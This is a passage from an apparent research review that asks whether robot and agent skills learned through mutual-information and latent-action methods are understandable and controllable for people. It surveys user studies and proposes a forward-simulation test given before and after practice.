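The researchers used videos of a robot arm to test whether a simple classifier could tell from the arm's movement which action the program had assigned. The mutual-information term helped tie actions to movements only when the method also had a component that represents variation within each action. Adding the term raised the classifier's accuracy from 27.6% to 69.0% in the full method, but lowered it from 37.9% to 24.1% in a version without that component.

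### Learning what a key does

Successful steering shows that people can learn what the keys do well enough to reach a goal. It doesn't show that the options were clear at first sight, because people can learn quite arbitrary controls. In *The role of training variability for model-based and model-free learning*, Velázquez-Vargas, Daw and Taylor (2024) had people use three keys to move a cursor around a grid. One key moved it down and to the left, one to the right, and one up and to the left. In the first experiment, 16 people practised a single route and 16 practised four. After 260 trials, both groups did equally well on the routes they had practised.

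When the start and the target changed, the people who had practised four routes did about as well as before. The others got much worse, which suggests that those people had partly memorised sequences of keys. If the five attempts at one of Rho and colleagues' mazes all used the same layout, some of the later successes could also have come from memory. Testing participants on a new maze would rule this out.

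The control tips are another complication. If participants read in them that one key turns the robot and another makes it walk, they were relying on names the researchers had supplied.

In air hockey, each of the five options moves the arm to one region of the table and holds it there, which is easy to describe. The fast strikes come from switching between options, so a viewer could describe all five correctly and still need practice to learn how to hit the puck.

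In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) describe a similar experience with a program that learned eight numbered actions from videos of platform games, without maximising mutual information. What each action does is unclear at first but stays the same across scenes, so learning the actions is "akin to learning the buttons on a new controller". This was the researchers' impression, not a measurement. It suggests that consistency may matter more for steering than initial clarity. *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021) formally requires consistency, meaning that the same input should have a similar effect in nearby states.

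### Other people at the controls

Few other studies have had people operate behaviours that a robot discovered by itself. *Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations* (Mehta, Parekh and Losey, 2021) describes a similar study, but its robot arm learned by moving objects into as many different states as possible, not by maximising mutual information, and people controlled it with a joystick instead of numbered options. Ten people cleared objects off a table and poured from a container, twice with the learned controls and twice with a standard system that moves the robot's hand directly. They had up to five minutes to practise with each.

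The learned controls were faster and needed fewer changes of direction. But participants' ratings were inconclusive, and on average they did not find the learned controls easier or prefer them. Mehta and colleagues believe that the robot's unexpected behaviour confused people. For example, it had learned to push objects off the table because that changes their state a great deal. Measuring only speed would have missed any such confusion. Their study also compared the learned controls with ordinary ones, which the GGSD tests did not do.

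Two other studies combine people and discovered options without asking anyone to choose the options. In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), 19 people played a cooperative game with an agent that chose its own options, and they earned 22 to 47% more than with a comparison agent. In *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans* (2022), people practised the discovered skills themselves, for instance to learn to park a simulated car with a joystick. Practising the task as separate skills improved their performance by about 40% compared with practising the whole task.

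*First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) illustrates the invariance argument with a keyboard. Scrambling the keys leaves the information in each key press unchanged but makes typing harder. The paper describes codes discovered by methods like DIAYN as "not necessarily intuitive for a user to control", but it does not test such codes on people.

Their remedy is to measure mutual information while a person gives the commands. A confusing control makes people's commands erratic, so the commands share less information with the state and its changes. In one experiment, 12 people steered a cursor with a mouse whose directions a program had rotated by a random angle. The program then adjusted the angle to raise the mutual information. People's mutual-information scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with how well they reached their targets.

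For some participants, though, the program ended up with a rotation of about 180 degrees, so the cursor moved the opposite way to the mouse. Reddy and colleagues point out that people find this easy to understand and reverse. A control that seems wrong at first but is easy to learn can therefore get a high score.

### Separating clarity from practice

Menapace and colleagues also measured how well people recognised the learned actions without first learning to control them. They trained their program on tennis videos and generated clips by repeating one learned action from each of 23 starting frames. Viewers labelled each clip as left, right, forward, backward, hitting the ball, staying still or "other". Agreement among viewers was 0.469 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with about zero for a rival method with an InfoGAN-style information loss. The fixed list of labels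 made the task easier than naming the actions from scratch.

The most useful addition to GGSD would be a forward-simulation test before and after practice. New participants, given no control tips, would watch each option once and then pick, from five clips, the one showing what a given key will do from a different position. They would then control the agent for five minutes and repeat the test from other positions. "Clear at first sight" has to mean clear after one demonstration, because nobody can know what a key does before seeing its effect.

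Guessing would be right 20% of the time. If people scored 85% before practice and 90% after it, the options were clear from the start, whereas a rise from 30% to 90% would mean people learned them through practice. People who scored poorly both times might still get the robot through the maze by watching where it goes and pressing another key whenever it goes wrong, in which case they could steer the robot without being able to predict what each option does.
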